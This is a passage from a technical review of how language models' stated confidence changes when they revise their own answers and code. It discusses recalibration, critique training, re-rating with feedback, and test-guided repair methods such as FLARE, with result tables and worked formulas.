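Huang and colleagues also tried to correct the models' confidence with temperature scaling, using a small network to choose the temperature for each task. They compared recalibrating once before the revisions, after every round, and once at the end. According to the abstract, recalibrating after every round worked best, but according to the results and conclusion, a single recalibration at the end did, with a markedly lower ECE than the other two. For Llama 2, recalibrating at the start or after every round left ECE well above its level without recalibration.

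It makes sense that a correction made at the start goes out of date. Take the case of the model whose confidence rises from 70% to 90% while its accuracy stays at 60%. If every answer has the mean confidence, dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 2.1 corrects the first round by lowering 70% to 60%. The same temperature lowers the later 90% only to 74%, which is still 14 points too high. Correcting it fully would take a temperature of about 5.4.

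The poor result for recalibration after every round is harder to understand, because that procedure also ends with a recalibration. If the temperature suited the latest answers, ECE should have been about as low as with a single recalibration at the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that alternating the two steps dilutes the effect of calibration, but this mostly restates the result.

The effects on accuracy are also puzzling. With recalibration at the start, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose steadily and overtook its result with long reasoning, even though a temperature doesn't change which answer is most probable. Temperature could affect accuracy if the model samples its answers at random, and so could ordinary variation between runs. It is still sound advice to fit the calibration curve to the version of the answer that users will see.

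### Other models drift in different directions

Repeated self-critique can lower a model's confidence as well as raise it. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four small models critique their answers and their stated confidence for five rounds, with all the earlier rounds in the prompt. The Llama model became less confident and the Qwen model more confident, while two reasoning models changed less. On average, calibration and discrimination got worse on factual questions and slightly better in mathematics. Accuracy did not improve noticeably.

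Zong and colleagues then tried training instead. GPT-4o compared a model's reasoning with a reference solution and critiqued the model's confidence. The model learned to produce such critiques from 2,000 examples. Each table cell gives ECE, then AUROC, for stated confidence.

| Model | Questions | Original | Self-critique | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single facts | 0.195 / 0.63 | 0.238 / 0.63 | 0.194 / 0.63 |
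| | Several facts combined | 0.226 / 0.61 | 0.238 / 0.60 | 0.179 / 0.64 |
| | Mathematics | 0.609 / 0.57 | 0.610 / 0.58 | 0.588 / 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | Single facts | 0.326 / 0.60 | 0.327 / 0.60 | 0.333 / 0.58 |
| | Several facts combined | 0.261 / 0.56 | 0.278 / 0.54 | 0.176 / 0.63 |
| | Mathematics | 0.480 / 0.27 | 0.516 / 0.27 | 0.432 / 0.33 |

Self-critique did not lower ECE in any row. Training improved calibration on questions that combine several facts, made little difference on questions about single facts, and left both models badly calibrated in mathematics. The DeepSeek model's AUROC of 0.27 means that its wrong answers in mathematics usually had higher confidence than its right ones, and self-critique did not change this. The critiques used in training contained information from reference solutions, which a model doesn't have when it critiques itself.

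In one study, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), models repeatedly revised answers that might contain social bias, and both their uncertainty and their calibration error fell. This would be expected if revision improved the answers or if the models started out underconfident. But uncertainty kept falling after performance had levelled off, so more rounds would eventually make such a model overconfident unless its confidence levelled off too.

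How confidence changes also depends on the type of question. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence in the first and fifth turns of a conversation and found almost no change on factual questions for any model, though with 15 questions per model, it could have missed a small drift. Confidence can also fall during a long task without becoming better at separating success from failure, as happened in Kaddour and colleagues' agent runs.

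### Rating the same answer again

Repeating the question seems to do little for calibration. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured P(True) over two turns of a conversation. P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones well in both turns, but it hardly moved when the user asked again or agreed with the model. It changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer. Stated confidence shifted with repetition, but mostly in Qwen2.5-7B, and not in response to evidence.

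Re-rating can work better if the model gets feedback on its earlier ratings. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate steps in solutions to mathematics problems as sound or unsound. They compared the ratings with human labels and told the model that it had rated about 83% of steps as sound, when the true share was about 91%. The model then re-rated other steps with this message in its prompt. The table gives the result for 1,000 steps, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

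| | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound steps found, out of 84 | 18 | 17 |
| Sound steps wrongly rated unsound | 144 | 76 |
| Gap between rated and true share of sound steps | 7.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 85.7% |

After revision, the model was less strict, which removed about half of its false alarms, but it did not find more errors. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, its accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.3%, which is within the noise. On the unbalanced data, calling every step sound would have been right 91.6% of the time. A further round of revision added little.

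These ratings are yes or no, so the gap measures only whether the model approves the right share of steps. Putting only the overall figure in the prompt worked about as well as including a detailed profile of the model's errors. The message therefore works much like the shift in Platt scaling, except that the model selects which ratings to change by looking at the steps again. Re-rating raised the F1 score for unsound steps from 0.15 to 0.19, while random changes that closed the gap equally well cut it nearly in half.

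The correction can also do harm. On a set of web tasks where the share of positive ratings was already nearly right, re-rating widened the gap from 0.4 to 38.6 points. Murugaboopathy and colleagues therefore skip the correction unless the measured bias is statistically clear, and they undo it if it doesn't help on new labelled examples.

Bui combines re-rating with a limited chance to revise. Before submitting an answer, the model lists two to four claims the answer depends on, gives each a confidence, and rechecks the least certain one. It may change the answer only if it finds a concrete error. The results below, before and after adding this check, are from 500 questions per model in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The skill scores are calculated from the other two columns.

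| Gemini model | Accuracy | Brier score | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 9% / 14% | 0.70 / 0.47 | −7.3 / −2.8 |
| 3.5 Flash | 31% / 35% | 0.58 / 0.49 | −1.7 / −1.1 |
| 3.8 Flash | 33% / 38% | 0.55 / 0.44 | −1.5 / −0.9 |
| 4.0 Argon | 46% / 47% | 0.44 / 0.34 | −0.8 / −0.4 |

Every Brier score improved, but the prompt also lowers confidence directly. It tells the model to multiply the confidences of the claims, so three claims at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80 give 0.48. It also tells the model to stay at or below 80% if any claim is uncertain. A model that gets 46% of its answers right would lower its Brier score by 0.18 if it switched from a constant 95% to a constant 70%, without checking anything. That is more than the improvement for three of the four models. The skill scores are still negative. AUROC would show whether the check helped the models recognize their wrong answers, but the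 paper doesn't report it for this comparison.

### Choosing which answers to revise

A model's confidence estimates might help it revise by showing which answers to leave alone, even if revision doesn't improve the estimates themselves. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this idea, ConFix, which puts the high-confidence facts of a long answer into the prompt and has the model rewrite the low-confidence ones. Li and colleagues later found that ConfTuner's better-calibrated confidence made self-correction more successful. Other methods more often gave low confidence to right answers, which the model then changed to wrong ones.

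The two rates from the start of this section show when selective revision pays. If a share $a$ of the selected answers is right, revision fixes a fraction $(1-a)f$ of them and spoils a fraction $a(1-k)$. It raises accuracy only if

$$(1-a)f>a(1-k),$$

which is the same as $a<A^*$. With $k=0.90$ and $f=0.15$, fewer than 60% of the selected answers may be right. If the model spoils 30% of right answers and fixes only 10% of wrong ones, the limit drops to 25%. A confidence score has to separate right from wrong answers very well to find a group that bad.

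Confidence scores that take little compute don't seem to predict reliably whether code is correct. Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues (2026) tested three small code models on HumanEval and BigCodeBench in *When Uncertainty Isn’t Enough*. They compared five measures of uncertainty: average token entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), stated confidence, P(True), an ensemble of entropy scores, and probes trained to predict how much the meaning of the output varies. Only P(True) with several samples correlated well with correctness.

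They then used the uncertainty scores in two ways. Regenerating uncertain programs lowered the share of problems solved in 11 of 12 configurations, by 3 to 10 points. Adapting how the model chooses tokens lowered it in 10 of 12. By contrast, regenerating programs after a verification step raised the share solved by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and by 8 to 20 points on BigCodeBench, with the largest gains for the weakest models.

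The formula explains most of this difference. A program that fails an accurate test is wrong, so $a=0$ in the selected group and revision can't break any correct programs. The group of uncertain programs contains many correct ones that revision can break. But a fresh attempt at the same problem should on average be about as good as the first, so a drop of up to 10 points suggests that the regenerated programs were worse than the originals. One possible cause is more random sampling in the second attempt.

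Lalwani and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to decide which programs to put through compute-intensive tests. This would save compute, but it would miss mistakes the model is confident about. Siddiq and colleagues use a similar filter for security, sending code for repair only when the model is unsure that it is secure. Their models were highly confident even in insecure repository patches, so such a filter could easily skip much of the code that most needs repair.

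These results fit earlier findings on outside feedback. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no convincing case of prompted models correcting themselves through their own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. It also found that self-correction worked well with reliable external feedback.

### Line scores that guide a repair

*FLARE* (Yao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) combines test results with line scores from a small diagnostic model, a six-layer network trained on 10,504 faulty programs. Eleven language models wrote the programs, and each program is labeled with its first wrong token. For each identifier, operator or keyword, the network receives the text, its grammatical type and the probability the language model gave it when writing the program. A line's score is the highest score among its elements.

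The repair loop has up to five rounds:

1. The program runs against a set of public tests. If it passes them all, the loop ends.
2. If it fails, the diagnostic model ranks the lines.
3. The language model receives the task, the program, the test results and one suspicious line, and writes a complete revised program. In the larger version of the method, it does this separately for each of the ten most suspicious lines.
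4. The revised program that does best on the public tests goes into the next round.

Separate hidden tests determine the final score. For each kind of feedback, the table cells give the share of problems GPT-4o-mini solved with one revised program per round, then with ten. Without any repair, it solved 44% of the LiveCodeBench problems and 36% of the BigCodeBench problems.

| Feedback in the repair prompt | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
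|---|---|---|
| Test results | 50% / 58% | 54% / 59% |
| Suspicious line | 51% / 55% | 50% / 58% |
| Both | 55% / 65% | 59% / 70% |

The line score clearly helps beyond the test results alone. With one revision per round, the gain is only 8 of 175 problems on LiveCodeBench, but it is 54 of 1,140 on BigCodeBench. The gain is larger with ten revisions, perhaps partly because pointing to ten different lines leads to more varied programs. Pointing to ten random lines would show how much of the gain comes from variety alone. The ablation with only the suspicious line removes the test results from the prompt, but the loop still uses tests to determine when to stop and which programs to select, so that row does not measure unaided revision.

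Newer models benefit too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 59% to 82% with one revision per round and to 90% with ten, compared with 77% and 85% for the strongest competing repair method.

On 100 failing LiveCodeBench programs, the diagnostic model ranked the first faulty line at the top in 67% of cases and among the top three in 75%. When a language model was asked to name the suspicious lines, the figures were 51% and 70%. But knowing the location is often not enough. Yao and colleagues read 418 programs that were still wrong at the end and judged that 253 had failed because the language model could not work out the right algorithm, even when the line scores pointed to useful places.

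FLARE produces better code, but there is no evidence that its confidence is calibrated. Its scores only rank the lines, and Yao and colleagues evaluate them only as a ranking. The scores could probably be turned into probabilities, because the training loss is a logarithmic score over all the elements of a faulty program. The network therefore already learns the probability that each element is the first error, given that there is an error. Adding these probabilities up within a line and multiplying by the probability that the program is wrong would give the probability that the first error is on that line. The results would need to be tested for calibration, especially on programs from models other than the 11 in the training data.

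### How confident to be once the tests pass

Test results are also useful evidence for confidence, but only if the tests can detect the fault. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) gives an extreme case. Language models repaired statistical programs that ran properly but described the data badly, and every program that ran passed the ordinary unit tests. Telling a model that its program had passed was no better than giving it no feedback, and often worse. The models needed feedback on how the program's predictions differed from the data.

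With better tests, a pass should raise confidence, but the right amount depends on how many attempts came before it. Suppose half of a set of problems are easy, with an 80% chance that any attempt is correct, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Correct programs always pass the public tests, and wrong ones pass 20% of the time. The model keeps making independent attempts until one passes. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt,

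$$\frac{0.8+0.1}{0.84+0.28}\approx80\%$$

are correct, where 0.84 and 0.28 are the chances of passing on an easy and a hard problem. Of those that pass only on the third attempt, the share is

$$\frac{0.16^2\times0.8+0.72^2\times0.1}{0.16^2\times0.84+0.72^2\times0.28}\approx43\%,$$

because most of the easy problems have already dropped out. A model that states 80% whenever the tests pass would be badly overconfident about the programs it had to revise most.

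Real attempts are not independent, since each revision starts from the last program and its test results. But task difficulty does seem to matter most in practice. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of repeated program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that whether a model recovers from a failed first attempt depends overwhelmingly on the task. The number of rounds is therefore an obvious variable to include when fitting a calibration curve for repaired code. Neither Lalwani and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues measured whether confidence in the final programs was calibrated, although both had the test results needed to do so.
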